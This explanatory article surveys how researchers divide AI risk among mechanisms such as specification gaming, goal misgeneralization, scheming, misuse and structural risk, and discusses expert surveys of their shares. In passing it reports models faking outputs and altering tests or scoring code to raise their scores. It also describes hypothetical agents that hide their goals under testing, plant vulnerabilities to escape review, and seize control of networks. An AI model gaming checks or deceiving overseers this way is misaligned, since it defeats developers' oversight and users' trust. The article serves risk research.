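# How researchers divide AI risk among different failure mechanisms

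## What does it mean to give a failure mechanism a share of the risk?

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. An AI system might pursue aims nobody intended, a terrorist group might use an obedient system to build a weapon, or rival companies might rush systems into use without checking them properly. Each of these is a failure mechanism, a process by which AI leads to serious harm. AI safety researchers disagree about which mechanism matters most, and some have tried to estimate how much of the risk comes from each.

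The numbers are usually answers to a question of this form: if AI led to a catastrophe, what would the cause be? In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind products such as ChatGPT, for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk then asked: "If this outcome occurred, what would most likely be its primary cause?" The models chose from malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures, and "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over the systems themselves. The median probability was 10%, and 88% of the answers named rogue AI. As Kauk points out, the models probably echo published polls and other human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself. The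 study is still a useful example because Kauk asked about the total risk and its cause separately.

### The mechanisms

To get from a mechanism, such as "AI systems sometimes cheat on tests", to a prediction, such as "humanity loses control of its future", someone has to supply the steps in between. The result is called a threat model. *Threat Models*, an entry by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn on the web forum LessWrong, describes it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, asks for two components: a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity can never recover). A threat model often needs several mechanisms, each of which can also appear in many other threat models.

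Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a training objective or instruction while defeating its purpose. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming when it scores highly on the evaluation but is not what the developers or users intended. In one of their tests, a model had to complete a batch of tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes cases ranging from a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race to the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026, apparently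 to cheat on tests.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training signal contains no error. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and in a new situation it keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got through the level skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the place where it used to be. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), competent behaviour that fits the wrong goal is enough, whether or not the system represents any goal internally.

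Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by what is wrong with the specification, meaning the rewards and training data. The specification is incorrect in specification gaming and incomplete in goal misgeneralization, where several goals fit the training data and lead to different behaviour only later. This distinction can be hard to apply. Rogero gives an example of reward hacking in which a medical model learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. By DeepMind's definitions, this looks at least as much like goal misgeneralization, since "find the pneumonia" and "find the hospital" both fitted the training data fairly well.

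Value drift is a change over time in the aims an AI system acts on. It can develop during long operation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told AI agents to run an investment fund so as to minimise carbon emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured profit. Every model they tested drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found newer models much steadier under this kind of pressure, but several continued the drift when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. Further training can also cause drift. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's stance on topics such as immigration shifts between the start and end of a training phase. A quirk can also pass from one model to the next. According to Rogero, OpenAI built a reward for a "nerdy" persona that happened to favour mentions of goblins,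 then used the resulting text to tune new models, and several models kept mentioning goblins as a result.

Scheming, which some researchers call deceptive alignment, is when an AI hides its real aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a hypothetical example in which a programming system earns reward for each code change that goes live after human review. The system learns the goal of getting changes released instead of writing good code, and takes shortcuts only where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and relax their checks, it plants a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. DeepMind's researchers say scheming is the risk that concerns them most. They think it requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, and enough capability to plan. Specification gaming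 is already common, and they expect planning ability to arise. They are least sure that misgeneralization will produce undesirable long-range goals, and rate that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when an amateur gets an AI system to explain how to obtain and release a dangerous pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. Definitions of misuse differ, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also requires the use to go against the developer's intent, which leaves out a government that builds a system to attack people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts states and corporations among the possible misusers. Someone whose main fear is an aggressive state with its own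 AI programme would therefore give misuse a very small share of the risk under the first definition and a large share under the second.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give a nuclear example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. If AI makes it much easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines, a state that fears losing its ability to strike back has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its leaders only want to defend themselves. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI systems.

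### Alignment risk and AI risk as a whole

Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, value drift and scheming are all forms or sources of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Alignment risk is the danger they pose. AI risk also includes misuse and structural risk, which would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted.

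Reducing the risk from misalignment might increase the risk from misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic but argue that aligned AI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows instructions can be told to do terrible things. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although methods that don't are possible in principle. If they are right, a technique could reduce the risk from misalignment while reducing total AI risk by less, or not at all.

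A failure mechanism's share of the risk is meaningless unless the total is specified. For example, a researcher might attribute half of the risk to scheming. If she means half of alignment risk, and she attributes 60% of AI risk to misalignment, then scheming accounts for 30% of AI risk. A reader who thinks she means half of all AI risk will overstate her estimate by two thirds.

A mechanism's share of the risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those that don't allow recovery. Someone could consistently expect misuse to cause most of the recoverable disasters and misalignment to cause most of the permanent ones. She would then give different shares in two surveys that drew the line in different places, even if her views hadn't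 changed.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The absolute probability of a catastrophe by one mechanism is the chance that the catastrophe happens and that this mechanism causes it. The conditional share is the probability that the mechanism was the cause, supposing that a catastrophe has happened. Multiplication connects them:

P(catastrophe caused by M) = P(catastrophe) × P(M was the cause | catastrophe)

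The upright bar means "given". If the total risk is 20% and scheming has a conditional share of 30%, the absolute probability of a catastrophe through scheming is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%. Both figures on the right have to refer to the same kind of catastrophe and the same period. (Kauk's question, like the researcher survey it copies, sets no deadline.)

The conditional share by itself carries no information about how likely the catastrophe is. Four imaginary researchers show how much it can hide:

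| Researcher | Total risk | Share for scheming | Absolute probability through scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| C | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| D | 60% | 10% | 6% |

A and B would give the same answers in a survey of causes, but their estimates of the total risk differ tenfold. A and C agree on the total risk but differ tenfold on the share they give the mechanism. A and D disagree on both the total and the share, but both put the risk from the mechanism at 6%.

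Real respondents do differ this widely. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard University event, before the event began. The comparison is rough, since the audience had selected itself, the wording differed a little and more than two years had passed. Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. LeCun could still answer the conditional question as a hypothetical, but his overall probability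 for each mechanism would remain effectively zero.

Multiplying a group's average total risk by the average share it gives a mechanism can misstate the group's average probability for that mechanism. Suppose one respondent gives a total of 40% and a scheming share of 50%, and another gives 2% and 10%. Their absolute probabilities for scheming are 20% and 0.2%, which average 10.1%. Multiplying the average total (21%) by the average share (30%) gives only 6.3%. The results differ because the respondent with the higher total also gives scheming a larger share, and a survey that publishes only the average or median answer to each question doesn't show this link.

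A severity rating measures how bad things would be if a scenario came about. In its analysis of how people might misuse transformative AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, rates each scenario separately for likelihood and severity, where a severity of 10 stands for certain existential catastrophe. Separating them is sensible because a scenario with a severity of 9 may be so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the total risk, while one with a severity of 2 may be likely enough to add a good deal. High severity means that catastrophe is likely if the scenario occurs, whereas a high conditional share means that the scenario is likely to have occurred if there is a catastrophe.

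A mechanism's frequency is just as easy to confuse with its share of the risk. Specification gaming is common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested did it in most of their eight settings, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code to raise their own scores. If a catastrophe ever happens, some AI system will almost certainly have been gaming its specification at around the same time, but the catastrophe counts toward specification gaming's share only if the gaming caused it.

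The last quantity is a ranking of worries, which shows their order but not how far apart they are. Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% produce the same ranking as shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. People also rank for reasons other than probability. For example, a researcher may put a mechanism first because it seems imminent or because too few colleagues work on it.

Kauk's 88% is the proportion of answers that put rogue AI first, so it belongs with the rankings rather than the shares of risk. Imagine a hundred respondents who all assign 40% to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other three causes. The tally for rogue AI would be 100%, even though every respondent gives it less than half the risk. Multiplying the 10% by the 88% therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of 8.8% for the risk from rogue AI. Kauk's description of the rogue AI option also covers flawed objectives, goal drift, power-seeking and deception,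 so the tally doesn't show how the models would divide the risk among specification gaming, value drift and scheming.

### When shares must sum to 100%

A mechanism's conditional share is its probability given that a catastrophe has happened. These shares must sum to 100% if the mechanisms are mutually exclusive and the list is complete, because each possible catastrophe then counts under exactly one mechanism.

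The six mechanisms defined above fail the first condition. If scheming arises from specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, as DeepMind's researchers believe, then a catastrophe through scheming involves all three. The researchers describe their risk areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and mention a case that combines misalignment and misuse, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

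Real accidents can also fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Two analysts who agreed on all these facts could still classify the death differently, one as a technical failure and the other as a result of competitive pressure.

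A survey can make its categories mutually exclusive by asking for the primary cause. Kauk does this openly, noting in the prompt that the causes can interact and asking respondents to choose the most important driver. The answers then have to sum to 100%, but they partly reflect each respondent's view of what makes one cause more important than another. A respondent could reasonably choose the first event in the chain, the last one, or the one that would have been easiest to prevent.

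It is harder to notice when a list of mechanisms is incomplete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has a separate area for mistakes, where the AI does not know that its output will lead to harm and nobody intended any. For example, an AI scientist might develop a destructive technology without recognising the danger. Such a case fits none of the six mechanisms well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from which Kauk took the four options, covers accidents under organizational risks, but Kauk's prompt has no "other" option, so a respondent with a fifth cause in mind had to assign it to one of the four.

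A total of 100% doesn't prove that the two conditions hold, either. Suppose a survey asks separately how often misalignment and misuse would play a part in a catastrophe, and someone answers 60% and 40%. If she thinks both would play a part in 20% of catastrophes, then only 60 + 40 − 20 = 80% involve at least one of them. The other 20% involve neither, even though her answers sum to 100%.

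## How have researchers divided AI risk into mechanisms?

When people are asked to divide AI risk among its causes, they can assign shares only to the mechanisms they are given. Researchers have drawn up many lists of mechanisms. Some divide catastrophes by who intended harm, others by what went wrong inside the AI system, how that led to disaster, or how bad the result was. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that writers also use the word "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, and its probability. A list of "AI risks" can therefore include both cyberattacks, which are events, and insufficient testing, which is a cause and may have made a cyberattack possible.

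### Technical causes and paths to catastrophe

In 2022, Kenton, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed published threat models for misaligned AI. Their review, part of the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, classifies each threat model by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to existential catastrophe. The cause can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. On one path, a system seeks power over people because power helps it achieve its aims. On the other, many systems interact in a way that leads to catastrophe, although none of them tries to seize control.

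Separating the technical cause of a failure from its path makes some disagreements easier to see. One researcher may expect companies to hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue crude measures of success, until nobody can steer the economy. Another may expect a single system to game its training in a similar way and then take over. They agree about the technical cause but not the path, so a survey limited to technical causes would miss their disagreement.

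The DeepMind team itself expected specification gaming and goal misgeneralization to both contribute, and power-seeking to follow. On that view, it is hard to assign a percentage of the risk to each cause, because the expected catastrophe requires both. The review also covers only misaligned AI, so any percentages based on its labels would be shares of alignment risk and would exclude misuse.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a forum post from the following year, calls the classification inadequate because some of the threat models need finer distinctions between technical causes. It instead offers a guide to each model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes further by describing risks along several dimensions and mapping scenarios as causal pathways, so that people can assess and reduce the danger at each stage. Such descriptions lose less information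 than a single label, but they are harder to turn into shares of risk for each mechanism, since a pathway with five stages could count toward five mechanisms.

### Kinds of cause and kinds of defence

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, divides the risks into four categories by kind of cause. Malicious use is an intentional cause, an AI race is an environmental or structural one, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AI is internal to the technology. Kauk turned these categories into survey options.

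They describe the four as proximate causes, meaning the ones closest to the harm, but that description fits the AI race poorly. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. The race contributes to the harm there only by making the other causes more likely.

The categories overlap elsewhere too. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of an AI system under organizational risks, although a thief acts on purpose. In their chapter on malicious use, they discuss people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents, and they return to people who build power-seeking AI with bad intentions in their chapter on rogue AI. This overlap matters little in a survey of dangers written for a wide audience, as theirs was, but it matters a good deal when respondents have to choose one of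 the four categories.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups dangers that call for similar defences. It separates misuse from misalignment because a developer needs different protections against a hostile person and a hostile AI system. The developer can hinder misuse by restricting access to dangerous abilities and guarding the model from theft. To protect against a misaligned system, the developer can improve oversight during training, and then treat the finished system much as a security team treats an employee it doesn't trust.

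Mistakes have no adversary, so DeepMind's researchers think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work fairly well against them. They judge severe harm to be significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of the plan. They also leave out structural risks, because a single developer can do little about them. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, and each may need its own solution.

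"Misalignment" in this plan doesn't mean quite the same thing as "rogue AI" in the *Overview*. DeepMind's researchers count harm as misalignment when the AI system or its training causes it and the designers would not endorse it. A lending system that rejects applicants because they belong to a minority qualifies, even if it does no planning and conceals nothing. If an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it where the user was, the plan classifies that as a mistake rather than misalignment. The plan also leaves goal drift to future work, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include it under rogue AI. If respondents to one survey assigned 50% to misalignment and respondents to another assigned 50% to rogue AI, the two groups would therefore not necessarily agree.

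### Domains of harm and degrees of lost control

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that its team gathered from published classifications. The team sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which cover catastrophes but also many other concerns, such as privacy, misinformation and environmental damage. A panel of experts has since used the subdomains in a Delphi study, a structured survey in several rounds.

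Its subdomains are defined by several different principles. One, in a domain defined by malicious actors, covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Another covers competition between developers, which is a structural condition. A third covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and a fourth covers dangerous capabilities, which do no harm until a person or an AI system uses them. Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and scheming would all fall mainly under conflicting goals, so a share for that subdomain can't help anyone choose among them. The MIT team classifies causes separately, by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

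Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, classify losses of control by their results alone. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. They derived three degrees from this exercise:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
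- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as when humanity dies out.

Stix and colleagues warn that their dividing lines are not exact. They used economic damage as a stand-in for severity and persistence, and plotted the scenarios on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100. They also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so a permanent AI takeover that kept people alive would be hard to place.

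Some researchers distinguish loss of control from its causes. Society first becomes vulnerable by giving highly capable systems enough access and authority to do great damage. The trigger can then be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a failure that has nothing to do with the system's aims. They argue that malfunctions would probably still occur even if researchers solved alignment. A survey respondent who assigns 40% to "loss of control" has therefore not necessarily assigned 40% to misalignment.

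Official definitions of "loss of control" also differ. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, uses the term only when people have no clear path to regaining control. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss need not be irreversible.

### The dispute over accident and misuse

A much older approach divides AI risk into harm by people who use AI to cause it and harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this as the prevailing approach and objected that it directs attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that failed.

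Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains contributed to the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

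Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compare the remedies that follow from each view. For misuse, the remedy is to change a malicious person's motives or access, and for accidents it is to make engineers more careful or more competent. When the risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the danger about as large as before. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

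Krueger (2023) took the argument further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and expects developers to release systems recklessly because much of the harm will fall on others. In Krueger's view, calling this an "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and understates the developers' responsibility. "Misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, whereas Krueger thinks most of the people involved are merely willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal gain.

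Krueger adds that a structural risk can also involve an AI system that has escaped control. A race could lead a company to release such a system, and the disaster would then be both structural and a case of misalignment. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the introduction that Krueger recommends, builds on the work of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who offered the structural perspective as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives. Survey designers who add "structural" as a third option beside accident and misuse treat it as an alternative to them.

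Several researchers defended the old division in replies to Krueger. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He finds that newcomers assume he means the second case even after he has explained many times that he means the first. Rob Bensinger considered the underlying idea natural, since developers either intended the terrible thing their system did or didn't. He would also call it an accident if a would-be dictator built an AI system and failed to align it, because what the dictator wanted would no longer matter.

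Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" and "structural" imply. Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded as though nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point.

As its defenders say, the distinction is useful for explaining what alignment researchers worry about. Shares in Bensinger's version can also sum to 100%, since every catastrophe is either intended or not. But the unintended category would include scheming, engineering errors, reckless competition and a war that nobody wanted, so a respondent could assign it 95% and reveal very little about what she expected to happen.

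The meaning of "intended" is also unclear. Krueger asked Bensinger whether it meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. A company that privately estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe and continues anyway doesn't seek a catastrophe, but it has foreseen that one could happen. Byrnes accepted that accident and misuse don't cover everything. He imagined two countries whose AI systems each obey their generals in a war that kills everyone.

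In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a slower way AI could cause harm. She thinks AI may well give some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that those people don't care about. Something of great value could be lost this way, even though nobody wants to do harm and the AI system may have no aims that conflict with its users'.

In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes replacing the division with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to gain power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and lawbreaking corporations. He observes that "misalignment" covers both a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas and one deployed throughout a major military, although the two threats are very different. His idea suits cases where people and AI systems work together. It helps less with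 Grace's scenario or a catastrophic malfunction, where there may be no attempt to take power.

### Faulty objective or wrongly learned goal?

The narrower division between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization has a similar problem. Researchers often describe this division as "outer" versus "inner" misalignment. In outer misalignment, the training objective was wrong. In inner misalignment, the objective was correct but the system learned something else.

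Some cases are easy to classify. The boat that circled to collect power-ups had a faulty objective, since the score rewarded circling. The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal. Its designers wrote the reward in code, so anyone can check that reaching the end of the level without the coin earned nothing.

An objective is harder to check when it relies on human judgement than when it is written in code. Suppose engineers review every code change that an AI system makes in training and grade them all correctly. After release, the system submits a harmful change disguised so well that the same engineers would have approved it. One could blame the objective, because it would have rewarded the deception, or the learned goal, because every grade the system actually received was correct. Blaming the learned goal has the advantage that hypothetical grades can't have shaped the system.

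That answer depends on what counts as a correct grade. If the system wrote good code in training only to win the engineers' trust, they rewarded the right actions done for the wrong reasons. Anyone who thinks training should reward the right reasons will call the feedback faulty after all. Scheming is therefore especially hard to assign to either side.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggests classifying a failure by its primary cause. A failure is "outer" if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and "inner" if the main cause was inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some patterns over others that fit the same data. This works when one cause clearly dominates, but Shah and other DeepMind researchers give examples in which both seem necessary. They imagine an AI trader that is rewarded for making money and penalised when someone catches it trading on inside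 information. The rewards are wrong because they reinforce fraud that goes unnoticed, and the system's reasoning is also wrong because it learns to keep track of whether anyone would catch it. They warn that the two kinds of cause "may not be clearly separable".

If a survey asks how much risk comes from faulty objectives and how much from wrongly learned goals, the answers will reflect differences in how respondents define the two categories as well as in what they expect to happen. Respondents could reduce this problem by classifying a few worked examples before giving numbers.

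### One stolen agent under every classification

A hypothetical company is racing a rival to sell an AI agent that manages computer networks. Its engineers grade the agent's work correctly throughout training, but the agent learns to keep the networks under its own control instead of keeping them running for their owners. Both goals led to the same actions in training. The agent recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. To beat its rival, the company cuts testing short and postpones security work.

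A hostile group then steals a copy and orders it to shut down one country's power grid. The copy obeys, locks the thieves out, and spreads to networks in other countries. Millions of people die before engineers regain control.

| What the classification divides by | Labels for this event |
|---|---|
| Technical cause and path (DeepMind, 2022) | Goal misgeneralization, followed by power-seeking |
| Kind of cause (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI race, organizational risks, malicious use and rogue AI |
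| Who has bad intent and which defences apply (DeepMind, 2025) | Misuse and misalignment |
| Domain of harm (MIT repository) | Cyberattacks, security weaknesses, conflicting goals, competition |
| Severity and persistence (Stix and colleagues) | Bounded loss of control |
| Whether people wanted the outcome (accident or misuse) | Misuse while the copy obeys the thieves, an accident after that |

Neither of DeepMind's classifications gives the race a label. The 2022 review classifies threat models of misaligned AI and has no category for the company's motives or the theft. The 2025 plan has an area for structural risk, but limits it to harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Better security at this one company would have prevented the theft, so the plan does not count the event as structural, even though the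 race explains why the security was poor.

But if the rival was about to lose an equally flawed agent to the same thieves, fixing the first company would only have delayed the disaster, and "structural" would fit. Even an investigator who knew everything about the first company would need to know about the rival to choose the label.

If the copy obeys the thieves to the end and just as many people die, the agent's goal has still generalised wrongly, but that goal plays no part in the deaths. Misalignment, one of DeepMind's 2025 labels, no longer applies, and neither does rogue AI, one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories. The event may not count as a loss of control either, because one of the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, and the thieves have control throughout. If instead nobody steals the agent and it seizes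 the networks from the company's own computers, malicious use is the category that doesn't apply.

Two respondents could both be certain that the original version of this story will happen in every detail. Asked for the primary cause, one could give 100% to the AI race because it came first, and the other could give 100% to rogue AI because it caused most of the deaths.

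## What shares do experts give when they are asked?

Few researchers have asked experts to compare the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and those who have did not all ask the same question. In 2020, three researchers asked AI safety and governance specialists what share of the probability they would give each cause, assuming an AI catastrophe happens. In 2025, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked for the absolute probability of a catastrophe from each of 24 risks. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what would likely cause a major AI disaster, and how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI.

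### The 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the most direct attempt so far to find out how specialists would divide the risk. Before the survey, other researchers had criticised the original picture of an AI catastrophe, which came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. It was no longer clear which scenario specialists found most plausible.

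In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 of them answered. Assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, respondents gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios".

The survey counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This broad definition includes a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have achieved. One reader pointed out that it also seems to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system, built in time, would have prevented. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Some respondents may therefore have divided a larger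 total risk than others.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and little of what people value survives |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future |
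| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence |
| War | Developments in AI bring about or worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe by deliberately using weapons |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind |

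The first scenario is named after a book by Bostrom. Clarke and colleagues later thought the name was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios. "What failure looks like" is an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Clarke and colleagues tried to define some of the scenarios so that they didn't overlap, although Clarke later acknowledged that they still do. Their definition of part 1 of "What failure looks like" excludes any case in which part 2 or "Superintelligence" also occurs. A researcher who expects AI systems to pursue crude measures of success for decades and then seize power would therefore have to count the whole catastrophe under part 2. She might give part 1 a share of zero, even though she thinks pursuing easy-to-measure goals will start the trouble.

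The three scenarios that involve misaligned AI differ mainly in how catastrophe happens, such as whether one system or many take over. They don't each match a single technical cause. "Superintelligence" could begin with a faulty training objective or a wrongly learned goal, and scheming could occur in both that scenario and part 2. The answers therefore don't include separate shares for specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or scheming.

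### Similar averages and strong disagreement

None of the five named scenarios stood out in the averages. Each had a median share between 10% and 12.5% and a mean between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. An even split among the six options would give each about 17%, so the means might partly reflect the number of options.

Scenarios can have equal averages even if no respondent considers them about equally likely. For example, five researchers might divide the risk among five scenarios, each giving 60% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other four. Every scenario would then have a mean of 20% and a median of 10%, although every researcher thinks one scenario is six times as likely as any other.

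The real answers were less regular but shared some of the same features. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more. Most respondents also considered several scenarios unlikely, with 96% giving at most 10% to at least one, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. If someone's answers sum to 100%, giving three scenarios at most 10% each leaves at least 70% for the other three. Most respondents therefore had a fairly definite view of where the risk lay, but they disagreed with one another.

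Clarke and colleagues also measured disagreement by the average distance between individual answers and the mean. This was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 across all six options. For comparison, they calculated what the distance would be if respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. One sixth of the answers for each option would then be about 83 points above the mean and the rest about 17 points below it, for an average distance of about 28. The actual disagreement was roughly a third to two thirds of that.

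Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had chosen their answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds on fair dice. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from rough guesses that the same people would have changed a week later. Clarke and colleagues asked each person only once, so they couldn't separate such guesses from settled differences of opinion.

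They did check whether people who gave a high share to one scenario also tended to give a high (or low) share to another, and found only weak correlations. This is some evidence against a simple split into two schools, one worried about AI systems and the other about people. But respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke noted that the correlations might have been stronger without that rule.

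Adding up the medians gives a misleading total for misaligned AI as a whole. The three misalignment scenarios had medians of 10% to 12.5% each, which add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's own answers, the median total was 50%. This often happens when a minority gives a much higher answer than the rest.

A later breakdown, based on means, combined the scenarios into larger groups:

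| Group | Mean conditional share |
|---|---|
| AI takeover ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like") | 49% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other scenarios | 25% |

The 26% doesn't quite fit Clarke and colleagues' published figures, since the means for war and misuse were each at least 15%, or at least 30% together. The one-hour rule may explain this. If different people skipped different scenarios, each mean came from a slightly different group, and the means would not have to add up to 100%.

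The share for AI takeover may also be a little too low, because a few of the "other" scenarios that respondents described were variations on one of the three takeover scenarios. But most of the "other" scenarios had never appeared in any public write-up. Clarke and colleagues took this as a reason for researchers to develop and examine more scenarios, especially since "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest without receiving a larger share.

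Of the respondents, 69% said they now gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than in their first year of work on AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may still think an AI system could improve very suddenly, but now expect a different catastrophe to happen first. If humanity dies out in a war, no AI system can take over afterwards, so a scenario's conditional share can fall because another catastrophe has become more likely to happen before it.

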